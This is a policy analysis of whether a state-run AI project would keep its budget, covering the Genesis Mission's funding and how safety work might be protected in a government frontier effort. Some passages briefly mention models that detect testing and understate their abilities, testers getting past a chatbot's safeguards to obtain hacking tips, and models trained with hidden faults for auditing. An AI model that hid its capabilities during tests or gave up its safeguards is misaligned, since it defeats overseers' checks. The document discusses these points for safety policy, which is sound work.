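A state project would have a rival that keeps advancing. After 1949, the Soviet threat raised nuclear spending more than institutional interest did, and the supporters of missile defence found new threats whenever an old one faded. Harris and Harris call China's AI laboratories genuine contenders. The managers of an American project could ask for money whether it was behind or ahead, either to catch up or to protect the lead.

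A state AI project would also have no agreed end point. Apollo lost its protection from budget cuts once astronauts had reached the Moon, and the Human Genome Project could close because anyone could check how much of the sequence was done. There is no accepted test for AGI or for superintelligence, which usually means AI far more capable than people. In the same week of September 2026, Sanders and Casar wrote a legal definition of superintelligence into their bill, and Trump told the United Nations that artificial intelligence would be renamed "super intelligence". Because the terms are so loose, a project's leaders could announce success and still need the full budget the following year.

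The suppliers are few, and they have committed to enormous spending. According to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a summary of Financial Times reporting, the combined free cash flow of Google, Meta and Amazon (roughly the cash their business generates minus capital spending) fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion a year later. Google's parent company, Alphabet, planned to raise $85 billion by selling securities, and Meta $95 billion. If private demand fell short of their expectations, these companies would be left with half-used data centres and large debts, and would have good reason to want the government as a customer. James Kurth's follow-on imperative would then apply to data centres as it once did to aircraft factories.

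In *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, an Arabic translation of his Financial Times column, the historian Adam Tooze writes that nuclear weapons contractors worked hard to keep Washington anxious so that their funding would continue. He cites a Brookings Institution estimate that the United States spent $5.5 trillion on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996.

A state AI project would probably be secret, which would make waste harder to find. But secrecy also kept local interests from defending the bomb project during the war. Contractors benefit most when a programme's existence is public but its results are classified, because they can lobby openly for money while critics cannot find out what it has achieved.

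### Reasons to doubt it

AI companies do not depend on the government in the way missile makers do. Tooze and the Mint article *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* both stress this difference from the atomic bomb, which the government started, paid for and controlled. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew by 48%. Microsoft's finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply. A company in this position can give up a government contract, as computer makers did in the 1980s when ordinary customers became more valuable to them than state AI programmes.

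This objection is strong while the boom lasts, but cloud revenue does not yet cover most of these companies' spending. The objection is also weaker for products that only a government would buy, such as models trained on classified data or data centres built to withstand sabotage, because their makers would depend on the next appropriation as much as any missile company does.

AI hardware also loses its value quickly. Berg and Ho spread the cost of a chip over four years, so a quarter of the original investment is written off each year. Unlike the bomb project's reactors and enrichment plants, a cluster of old chips can be switched off, which should make an AI project easier to end. But a project that continued would have to replace about 7 million of its 27 million chips every year. This would give suppliers steady and very profitable orders, like those for Golden Dome's short-lived satellites.

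The biggest weakness of a future coalition is the shortage of local jobs. Apollo employed about 400,000 people at its peak. Building a data centre may take thousands of workers, but running it usually takes no more than a few hundred. Berg and Ho assume that 80% of a project's money would go on hardware, much of which comes from Asia. In the earlier example with contracts in 260 congressional districts, members needed to count about 24% of the money as local benefit. If all the hardware money went abroad, the remaining 20% would not be enough. Some of the hardware money would stay in the United States, with Nvidia and new chip factories in Arizona, but that helps only a few districts.

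Many of the districts that would get the data centres do not want them. In November 2026 voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. A poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 53% of Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. Members of Congress fought to bring the Super Collider to their states, but a member who won a data centre might anger voters at home. The government could avoid some local votes by building on land it already owns, such as the sites of the Energy Department's laboratories. That would favour the few states that have such sites and give members from other states little reason to defend the project.

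## The Genesis Mission, November 2025 to December 2026

The US government has a large programme for using AI in science, the Genesis Mission, but it does not build frontier models. President Trump created the programme by executive order on 24 November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. McKenzie (2025), in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*, reported that members of the administration were comparing its scale to that of the Manhattan Project and Apollo. In June 2026 the department's chief of staff, Carl Coe, said it was "on par with" both, according to MeriTalk (2026).

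One year is long enough to see where the money came from and how Congress reacted when the administration asked for more, but too short to tell whether the budget will outlast its purpose.

### AI for science

The mission's goal is to make American science and engineering twice as productive within ten years. The department is building a computing platform that brings together its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models, and it plans to connect the platform to laboratories where robots run the experiments.

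Scientists have long simulated reactors and power grids on supercomputers, but detailed simulations are slow. An AI model trained on the results of past simulations can estimate new cases much faster. A power grid project led by Brookhaven National Laboratory aims to work through up to 1 billion scenarios in 24 hours, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). Other teams want AI agents to choose an experiment, run it on automated equipment and use the result to plan the next one.

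The mission uses frontier AI but does not build it. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have signed agreements with the department, and partners are expected to contribute computing power, access to models or expertise. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, points out that many of the mission's projects will need specialised scientific models, and that private companies are well ahead of the government in both models and computing. The closest the mission comes to frontier development is a $30 million award to Argonne National Laboratory for a group that plans to build "self-improving" models for science, a tiny fraction of what technology companies spend on AI.

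Since the autumn of 2026 the department has followed Trump in calling AI "Super Intelligence", though its projects are much the same as those it described as AI in July.

### A year of announcements

The executive order committed no funding. In December 2025 the department announced its first $320 million of awards, most of them to its own laboratories. They included $40 million for the American Science Cloud, which will store AI models and data and share them with researchers. In February 2026 the department published a list of 26 "challenges", from fusion power to cleaning up nuclear sites.

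In March 2026 the Department of Energy invited teams to compete for $293 million. *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission* (2026) describes small awards of $500,000–750,000 for nine months and large ones of $6–15 million for three years. Winners of small awards could compete for large ones later. The department received about 5,000 submissions, which it says was twice the response to any previous comparable call.

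Coe said in June that the department might make 50 awards at first. On 22 July it announced 278. Universities lead 168 of the projects, the department's laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations 4. The largest award, for nuclear energy, is worth $60 million over three years. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, said in November that the projects were in all 50 states, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. The subheading of the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) is less clear. It refers to projects selected from a response "spanning all 50 states", which could describe the applicants rather than the winners.

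Also on 22 July, the White House announced commitments of more than $5 billion from over 15 federal agencies, and the list of challenges grew from 26 to 33. The new list included finding the causes of chronic disease and designing weapons components faster. In October the department added 12 large awards, worth $159 million, and six small ones, bringing the total to 297 projects. By November companies and other partners had pledged $2.5 billion, up from $800 million in July.

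The 297 projects will cost $434 million, according to UA.News' *US DOE announces $159M in AI grants for science*, which cites Science News. The December 2025 awards bring the total to about $750 million. A year of spending at the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would be $122 billion today, and $750 million is about 0.6% of that. If the agencies and partners also delivered all $7.5 billion of their pledges within a year, the total would reach only about 7% of it.

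### New money and relabelled money

Much of this money was already in federal research budgets, or is not federal money at all.

| Announcement | Amount | What it consists of | New federal money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First awards, December 2025 | $320 million | Awards mostly to the department's laboratories | Some, from the 2025 reconciliation law |
| Call for projects, March 2026 | $293 million | Awards from six existing offices | Probably little |
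| Federal agencies, July 2026 | more than $5 billion | Research awards, funding calls, data and facilities | Not stated |
| Partners, November 2026 | $2.5 billion | Computing, access to models, credits and other support | None |

IFP found that most of the money in the first two rounds came from the department's regular appropriations or its laboratories' own research funds. The clearly new money is the $265 million that the July 2025 reconciliation law provided for AI in the department, including $115 million for its nuclear weapons agency. Even if all of that had gone into the two rounds, it would have covered only 43% of their total. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) notes that the department opened applications for some of the December awards in 2024, a year before the mission existed.

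The $5 billion is harder to break down because the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) does not separate new spending from research the agencies would have paid for anyway. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that the Defense Department expected to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion in 2027. Congress has not yet approved the 2027 money. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine, promised more than $400 million for 20 test sites and another $100 million for preparing data.

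The companies' pledges are mostly in kind. AIP reported that Google, for example, promised $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for using their models. Credits valued at the price customers pay may cost the company much less to provide. In return, partners get access to the department's data, expertise and equipment, and scientists who build their work around one company's models may later want to buy more from it.

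Relabelling existing money can still change what scientists do. If an office moves part of its usual grant budget into a call for AI projects, researchers who depended on those grants have to propose work that uses AI or look for funding elsewhere.

### What Congress has done

The administration's main request for new money was $1.2 billion in fiscal 2027 for an Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would support the mission and buy several AI supercomputers. In April Coe said the department needed "a lot more" than the White House had allocated, but found it hard to say how much. "It's a bigger number than you can see", he said, according to FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals*. He was most concerned about the years after 2027. Gil told Axios that the mission would need larger appropriations for research and a bipartisan law establishing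 it if it was to last (*Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026).

Neither has happened yet. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reported in November that both chambers had rejected the $1.2 billion request, though neither had finished its spending bills. The House committee's bill left out the new office but gave the department's Office of Science $8.5 billion, including unspecified support for Genesis. The Senate committee's draft, released in November, would allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. That is about 39% of the sum requested for the new office and less than 1% of the $54.2 billion the draft would give the department.

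The mission's breadth may have made it harder to defend. In mid-2026 IFP argued that the Manhattan Project had one goal while the mission had 26, and that the department should choose a handful of challenges with measurable results. But it warned that members of Congress might oppose a shorter list if it left out the laboratories in their states. The department instead expanded the list to 33 challenges by the end of July. The theory of distributive politics would predict this choice, though a longer list also makes the programme's purpose harder to explain.

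In October Representative Chuck Fleischmann, whose subcommittee wrote the House version of the energy bill, expected the bill to pass before the current stopgap expires on 11 December, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*. By the end of November Congress had not finished any of the year's 12 regular spending bills. The House had passed three and the Senate none, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. Senator Mike Rounds, an appropriator, said he heard nobody talking about finishing the bills (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*).

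On 2 December negotiators were moving towards another stopgap, lasting until late March, according to Bloomberg's *US government shutdown talks intensify as Democrats seek limits*. They had not settled a dispute over limits on the war with Iran. The White House has asked Congress to add some of its priorities to the stopgap. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* names Golden Dome and Artemis among them, but not Genesis. Unless Congress adds funding for Genesis, the mission will continue at 2026 levels, which Congress set before it received the $1.2 billion request.

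Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but Trump will still be president. David Lewis's figures suggest that agencies are in most danger when their opponents hold both Congress and the White House. Democrats have also objected less to the mission than to the administration's cuts to the department. Representative Deborah Ross, the senior Democrat on the House energy research subcommittee, welcomed the mission in December 2025 but said that the cuts would damage it. President Biden's administration had proposed a similar AI programme for the department's laboratories, though it never got past planning. The work could therefore continue under another name.

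### Claims of displacement

Many scientists worry that AI is displacing other research. When the department created the AI and quantum office in late 2025, one observer told Cho, "We can't abandon the rest of science". Cho also reported fears that the Office of Science, the country's largest funder of the physical sciences, would shrink and be left with only the remaining research.

The 2027 budget request would have cut the Office of Science by $1.1 billion, or 13%, almost as much as it proposed for the AI and quantum office. *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the request would have reduced research funding in most Office of Science divisions, with deep cuts to Earth and environmental science.

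The request would also have cut the NSF's budget from $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) quotes Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under Biden. He called the Genesis awards a good thing but worried about announcing them alongside such a large cut. He argued that Genesis could not replace the NSF's work, which had helped to produce modern AI.

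Genesis is unlikely to be the main reason for these proposals. Six months before the mission began, the administration had already proposed cutting the NSF's budget by 57% for fiscal 2026. Its proposed NSF cut for 2027 would save $4.8 billion, four times what it requested for the AI and quantum office. Congress rejected the 2026 cut, as FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* reported, and the House committee has proposed more money for the Office of Science in 2027. Measured by whole agencies' budgets, Congress has so far prevented most of the administration's large proposed cuts to other science.

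Displacement within an agency is harder to see. If the Office of Science's total budget barely changes while it pays for new AI awards, its spending on other work has to shrink. In an interview, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

The most specific claim is that nuclear physics grants fell by 18% in 2026, to $196 million. It comes from *DOE's AI Genesis Mission Shifts Funds From Traditional Grants*, a blog post by Granted AI, which sells services to grant applicants, so it needs to be checked against the department's accounts. The company also says that running accelerators and other facilities takes more than half of the field's $866 million budget and that these costs have risen, so Genesis would explain only part of the fall even if the figure is right.

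### Signs of a self-sustaining budget

Widening goals are the easiest sign of a self-sustaining budget to find in Genesis. The list of challenges grew by about a quarter in five months and now covers subjects far from energy. According to IFP, the original 26 came largely from projects already under way at the department's laboratories, which suggests that existing work shaped the goals at least as much as any need for the results. But the programme is new, and its managers are not replacing a goal they have reached or given up, so the widening is weaker evidence than it was for missile defence after the Cold War.

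The mission also has no agreed overall target. There is no standard way to measure the productivity of American science, and Coe and Gil disagree about whether productivity should double in five years or ten. In December 2025 Gil told Congress that he would judge progress by computing capacity, the size and readiness of datasets, the models' ability to solve problems, and how many scientists used them. Most of these could improve without leading to any discoveries. But some of the challenges have clear targets, such as halving the time to build a nuclear plant, so Congress could hold those parts of the mission to account.

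The mission's defenders usually talk about competition with China and the speed of discovery, and rarely mention jobs. Gil told Congress that if an adversary adopted these methods first, it would be "1,000x better", not 10%. That claim is hard to test, but unlike an argument from jobs, it concerns the programme's purpose.

It is too early to look for the two strongest signs of a self-sustaining budget, which are funding that continues after the goal is met or abandoned and a programme that survives bad technical reviews. The first nine-month awards will not finish until 2027.

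A growing number of people want the mission to continue, including researchers at 369 institutions. Teams with small awards must apply for the large ones by 17 December 2026, six days after the stopgap expires. The department also plans a fellowship for about 100 doctoral students, with $20 million in fiscal 2027 and up to $100 million in total if Congress provides it. A five-year, $1 billion partnership with Japan could make the mission awkward to cancel, as foreign partners did for the space station.

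But these interests are weak. Spread evenly over 435 congressional districts, $434 million comes to about $1 million each, and about half of the total is for awards that last three years. Congress cancelled the Super Collider even though it would have brought each district $1.5 million a year in 1993 dollars. The mission's supporters have so far not secured the $1.2 billion that would have given it a substantial budget of its own.

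### Safety and security

The executive order deals mainly with security. It required the energy secretary to prepare a plan for protecting the mission's datasets by the end of March 2026. The department also had to follow federal rules on classified information and cybersecurity, and to vet outside users before giving them access to the platform. These measures are meant to stop people from stealing or misusing data and computers. They do not address whether an AI model does what its users intend. The order also committed no money, so it could not reserve a share for safety work.

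The awards have not filled this gap. None of the original 26 challenges is about AI safety, nor are any of the 12 large awards described in ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026). The closest is an Argonne project that will use AI to write and verify scientific software. Some of the smaller projects probably check the reliability of their own models, but that is ordinary scientific practice. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the government's centre for testing frontier models, is taking part in the mission, but the White House lists its role as work on automated laboratories and the detection of biological threats. The administration proposed cutting the institute's budget by 28% for 2027, according to APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026).

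Companies test the general-purpose models they supply to the mission, and most of the scientific models do narrow jobs under expert supervision. It is reasonable to rely on these checks, with little safety research by the mission itself, for a model that predicts the properties of a new material, since researchers can make the material and measure it. The checks are less reassuring for the challenge that would use AI to automate safety analyses and plan work at hazardous nuclear sites. IFP reports that the challenge's target is to cut planning and documentation time by half, which does not measure how often the analyses are wrong. In the 1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission relied on computer programs that had failed to predict what would happen in its own emergency cooling tests.

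## What would happen to safety work in a state-funded AI effort

The Genesis Mission can leave most safety testing to the companies that supply its models. A government that built frontier models would have to do that testing itself, along with research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. The testing and research would compete with model development for people, computing power and money.

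### Why safety might lose priority

A government would probably start a frontier project because it feared that a rival would get there first. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, grant the main assumption behind this fear, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. That could happen only if AI improved very quickly, because slow improvement would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. But quick improvement would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the AI, and methods that worked on one model might fail on a much stronger one. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a race encourages governments to move resources from control research to capability.

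In one example, US officials see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence, which would threaten human survival. They also see a 20% chance that China will build one if the US holds back. They regard that outcome as equally bad, so they go ahead.

Similar arithmetic can discourage officials from delaying for safety research. Suppose another six months would cut the risk of losing control from 10% to 6% but give China a 5% chance of finishing first. The officials would put the chance of disaster at 5% + (95% × 6%) = 10.7%, slightly higher than the 10% from going ahead at once. They could take safety seriously and still refuse the extra research, and an exaggerated report of Chinese progress would make them more likely to refuse. Secrecy makes such exaggeration harder to catch. Belfield partly blames secrecy for Cold War panics such as the "missile gap", when Americans wrongly believed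 the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles.

People inside the project would have their own reasons to play down risks. Managers can show the president a more capable model by a promised date, while a safety team can at best show that nothing went wrong, and it can rarely prove that its work was the reason.

Outside pressure would be weaker too. A private company has to worry about lawsuits, regulators and journalists, but a classified government project could escape most of them. The state would also be building the technology it was supposed to regulate, as it did with nuclear power until 1974.

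### Why safety might gain

Private companies also race each other. Barnett and Scher, who oppose a national project, judge that the risk of losing control of AI would be just as high under lightly regulated companies. Belfield, also relying on informed judgement rather than measurement, ranks a national project above private companies on safety, and a project shared with allies higher still.

Belfield reasons that companies have to satisfy shareholders before their cash runs out, and do not bear the full cost of harm to others. Competition affects their safety rules directly. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Anthropic's policy in 2025 let the company lower its own required safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. A single national project could set one limit for all frontier work in the country. Congress would also know which official to question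 when something went wrong.

Berg and Ho estimate that a project that combined the country's chips might gain about a year, and it could spend some of that time on testing. Tight security would help protect the lead. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company's security was likely to stop criminal gangs, let alone a foreign state. However, government security means intrusive vetting and work in small windowless rooms, which might drive away good researchers, including those who work on safety.

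Katzke and Futerman doubt that a government could safely use a long lead. If superintelligence would leave other countries defenceless, a nuclear-armed rival that saw the United States pulling ahead would have reason to sabotage or attack the project. The rival would hold back only if it did not understand the danger, did not know how far the project had got, or thought it could still win. It would think it could win only if the race were so close that nearly all resources went into capability and no time was left for safety.

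This objection is weaker if AI brings only gradual military gains, because a rival would then have less reason to attack. But the project would also have less reason to hurry. In either case, a lead gives the project's managers only the opportunity to put safety first. The Manhattan Project did not slow down when the fear of a German bomb faded. Whether an AI project slowed down would depend partly on who controlled the money for safety work.

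### How an 8% overrun can cut safety by 72%

Suppose a project has a fixed budget of 100 and plans to spend 90 on capability and 10 on safety. Capability then costs 8% more than planned, or 97.2. If managers refuse to delay or shrink the models, safety gets the remaining 2.8, a cut of 72%. The percentage cut is nine times the percentage overrun because the capability budget was nine times the safety budget. An overrun of just over 11% would leave nothing for safety.

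An overrun of 8% would be small by the standards of earlier programmes. Clinch River's estimated cost more than tripled in real terms. Congress often but not always provides extra money for overruns. Safety research on ordinary reactors shrank when the White House budget office refused an increase.

A reserved share of 10% changes who bears the overrun.

| Arrangement | Spent on capability | Spent on real safety work | Total |
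|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 8% overrun, no protection | 97.2 | 2.8 | 100 |
| 8% overrun, 10% reserved, fixed total | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 8% overrun, 10% reserved, total raised | 97.2 | 10.8 | 108 |
| 8% overrun, 10% reserved, 7.2 relabelled | 97.2 | 2.8 | 100 |

If the total budget is fixed and a share is reserved for safety, the project can afford only about 93% of the capability work it planned (90 ÷ 97.2). To fund all of that work, the government must add 8 to the budget, including 0.8 for safety.

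In the last row, managers comply with the rule on paper by calling 7.2 of capability work "safety". They might not have to lie, because training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and more useful, and testing what a model can do helps both the people trying to improve it and those trying to contain it. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research than to detect how much computing a company uses. One workable rule would be to exclude from the safety count any work the project would have done even if its managers cared only about capability.

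A larger safety budget is less vulnerable to overruns. Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. At that share, the same 8% overrun would cut safety funding by 16%. Spending early also helps, because a late overrun cannot take money that the safety team has already spent. In Gan's model, there is another reason to spend early: knowledge gained sooner reduces the danger from every later AI model.

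The model also suggests that more safety work need not slow a project much. Gan assumes that the pace of capability research rises with the square root of the computing it gets. If a project doubled safety's share of computing from 10% to 20% and cut capability research from 90% to 80%, the pace would fall by about 6% (√(80 ÷ 90) ≈ 0.94). The slowdown would be larger if progress depended more heavily on computing than Gan assumes.

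Gan mainly asks whether extra computing for safety work should come from customers or from capability research. In the model's central case, taking it from customers is a smaller sacrifice if they can use the computing that becomes free when capability research finishes. A secret state project would have few customers, so it would have to take nearly all the extra computing from capability research, which its managers would be most reluctant to cut.

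### Seven safety features

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse takes no view on whether there should be a national project. Her seven safety features draw on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, and on ideas from nuclear regulation, aviation, car manufacturing and government communications.

| Feature | Main proposal | Connection with money |
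|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Staff report dangerous abilities at set points and can dissent without reprisal | None |
| Pause protocols | Any technical worker can halt a training run | None |
| Board oversight | Civilian experts approve or block the training and internal use of the largest models | None directly |
| Audit and risk monitoring | A special inspector general checks safety practices, and a separate team estimates the risk of catastrophe | GAO could also audit spending |
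| Geopolitics division | A separate office tracks rivals' progress and plans for crises | None |
| Verification project | An Energy Department laboratory develops ways to check that countries obey AI treaties | Needs its own staff and contracts |
| Automated research plan | The board limits how far AI may speed up AI research, and safety teams list work for it to do | None |

A worker who suspects an extreme and imminent risk during a run contacts one designated person, who pauses it. The worker must justify the pause to the audit and risk teams within about an hour, and a longer pause goes to the board. Developers must present a *safety case* before they start training a model, move to a new stage or give the model more access. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the next step is safe. The developers can continue only if a supermajority of the board approves.

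Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a full safety case for a model much more advanced than today's, so a project that followed her rules would probably have to pause. It would then need to know whether its rivals had paused too, which is the purpose of the verification project. Katzke and Futerman illustrate why this matters with a simple game between two countries. Each scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. With these invented scores, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will do the same. Reliable inspection could raise that chance at much less cost than a race.

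None of the seven features sets a budget for safety. This is a serious gap, because the auditors, testers and risk team would all need salaries and computing. If the project paid for these, an overrun could leave them with full legal powers but too few people to use them. The shuttle programme controlled the funding of the safety engineers who were meant to check it. Still, the board could block a decision, which the genome project's ethics researchers could not do even though they had a reserved share of the budget.

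### Four ways to protect the money

**A reserved share** needs a narrow definition of safety work and an outside auditor who can inspect staff time and computing records. It should cover computing as well as money, since a well-funded safety team without access to chips could do little with frontier models. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the government could require companies to use a set percentage of their computing for safety research, ideally in the open. In a secret project, only auditors with security clearance could check compliance.

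A promise is worth much less if nobody can enforce it. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. Within a year it disbanded the team responsible, and one of the team's leaders said on resigning that the team had struggled to get computing power.

Setting aside a percentage of the project's budget for safety gives safety researchers a stake in the project's growth. If they advised a long pause and Congress cut the total budget in response, their own budget would fall too. A minimum set in dollars would avoid this, though legislators would have to raise it as the project grew.

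**A separate safety body with its own appropriation** best protects safety work against an overrun, because the project's managers cannot spend another agency's money. But the body also needs a legal right to examine models before they are finished, its own computing, and the power to make the project respond. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, has only some of these. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that it has no regulatory power and that companies do not tell it how they train their best models. It is also not separate from the government's efforts to promote AI, since it is a directorate of the department that is spending £2 billion on a national AI plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

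Congress could still shrink a separate safety body while funding the AI project in full. David Lewis's study of federal agencies found no clear evidence that having its own budget line made an agency last longer. There is a precedent for a separate body, though. When Congress split off nuclear regulation in 1974, it gave the new regulator its own research office.

**Releasing funds on safety evidence** would give project managers a financial reason to do safety work. Congress could approve a year's capabilities funding but hold back half until the board accepted a safety case. For this to succeed, officials would have to write the standard before seeing the results, the project could not pay the testers, and the government would have to be willing to withhold the money. American nuclear regulators can ask for a reactor design with an expected frequency of large core meltdowns below one in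 10,000 years. AI has no agreed equivalent, and test results may understate what a model can do if it detects that it is being tested.

The pressure to approve weak evidence would be intense once thousands of people and billions of dollars' worth of chips were waiting. The condition should apply only to money for capability work, because otherwise a bad result would also stop the research needed to fix the problem. IFP proposes a milder version for automated AI research, in which crossing a risk threshold would trigger incentives to move people and computing towards making that research safer or putting existing AI to use. Contractors would probably resist this less because they would keep much of their work.

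An end date means a programme's supporters must win a vote to continue it, whereas normally its opponents must win one to stop it. The date needs to be set in law, with an independent review beforehand and jobs for the staff to move to afterwards. It should end the funding whether or not the project has met its goal, because a date by which a model must be ready would create the kind of schedule pressure that preceded the shuttle accidents. Even a funding deadline might tempt managers to rush out something impressive before the vote.

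Funding for safety work should continue after the programme's end date. Models already in use would still need monitoring, as would any stolen copies. The United States is still paying to clean up waste from the Manhattan Project, which had no plan for disposing of it.

### What governments spend now

The AI Security Institute is one of the largest public bodies doing AI safety work. Britain's science and technology department planned to give it £66 million in 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years (DSIT 2025). If prices rise by 2% a year, its budget will buy about 16% less in 2029–30 than in 2025–26. The department's total research budget will grow in real terms over the same period.

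The New York Times put the institute's staff at roughly 100 in mid-2026. DSIT says in its 2025–26 annual report that the institute has more than 100 technical staff alone, who have tested more than 30 advanced models. Apart from senior leaders, these staff can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down pay worth millions at AI companies. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a £27 million fund (in total, not per year) for outside researchers, with money from several partners.

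The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, will receive about $10 million in 2026, according to the New York Times. That is about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget, although most of the leading companies are American.

Nobody has a good figure for the share of AI research spending that goes to safety. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that about 2% of AI research articles published between 2017 and 2022 were about safety. This estimate counts papers rather than spending, and many of the articles were unrelated to frontier models.

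*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* estimates the companies' own share by using a language model to sort their publications by title. The sample, described on the author's companion page, *safety blogs*, was 59 posts by OpenAI, 86 by Anthropic and 233 papers by Google DeepMind. The comparison between companies is unreliable because a post on a company's front page is partly publicity, while an index of papers is closer to a record of what researchers do. Companies may also publish safety work more readily than capability work that competitors could copy, so the method probably overstates safety's share of their spending. The 5% of computing given to safety in Gan's model is an assumption for a scenario.

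### How much would be justified

The economist Charles Jones has made the best-known estimate of what society should spend to reduce the risk from advanced AI. His working paper starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least that large.

US policymakers commonly value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger is spread over 20 years, spending about 5% of GDP a year could be worthwhile, provided it works. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, then uses a model that allows for different levels of risk and effectiveness. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the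 cases he considers, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight.

According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Jones's minimum of 1% of GDP is more than $310 billion a year for the United States, and some of his scenarios justify over 20%. That minimum is more than 3,000 times the roughly $90 million a year that the British and American institutes receive together. Companies' safety spending narrows the gap by an unknown amount. Jones's minimum is also two and a half times the annual cost of an AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

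*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a still higher figure. It finds that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the danger, even at the very low risk estimates associated with the AI researcher Yann LeCun. But this figure is an upper limit on what a research programme would be worth, because it assumes the danger would be removed for certain, which no programme can guarantee.

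Jones's argument depends heavily on how much risk each extra dollar removes, which nobody has measured. Experienced safety researchers are also scarce, so a government that tried to spend $310 billion next year would mostly bid up their pay and buy computing power they were not ready to use. His estimate strongly supports expanding safety work quickly, including the training of new researchers, but it gives little guidance on how much to spend next year.

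### Could safety work outlive its usefulness?

A safety programme could acquire a self-sustaining budget of its own. Its goal has no clear end, and a year without a disaster might mean that the work succeeded or that there was little danger. A safety body that always finds problems will also always have a case for a larger budget, even if its findings are useful. The British institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and companies use the results to strengthen their safeguards.

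The risk would be greatest if a large project reserved a generous share of its budget for safety work but had few people qualified to spend it. Ten per cent of the budget of a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would be about $12 billion a year, roughly 150 times the British institute's budget. Much of that would probably go to contractors, who would want the government to keep requiring their tests whether or not the tests predicted anything.

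For now, safety work is much more likely to be underfunded than to keep more money than it needs. It supports few jobs in any one district, and neither the British institute's budget, which is shrinking in real terms, nor the American centre's $10 million suggests a powerful lobby.

A programme can still check whether it is making progress. The British institute's testers recently took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking tips. If equally skilled teams need longer with each new model, the safeguards are probably improving. For alignment research, one team could train models with hidden faults and count how many faults another team finds. A method that kept missing the faults should lose its funding, but the total safety budget should not fall, because the failure would show that the problem was harder than the researchers had thought.
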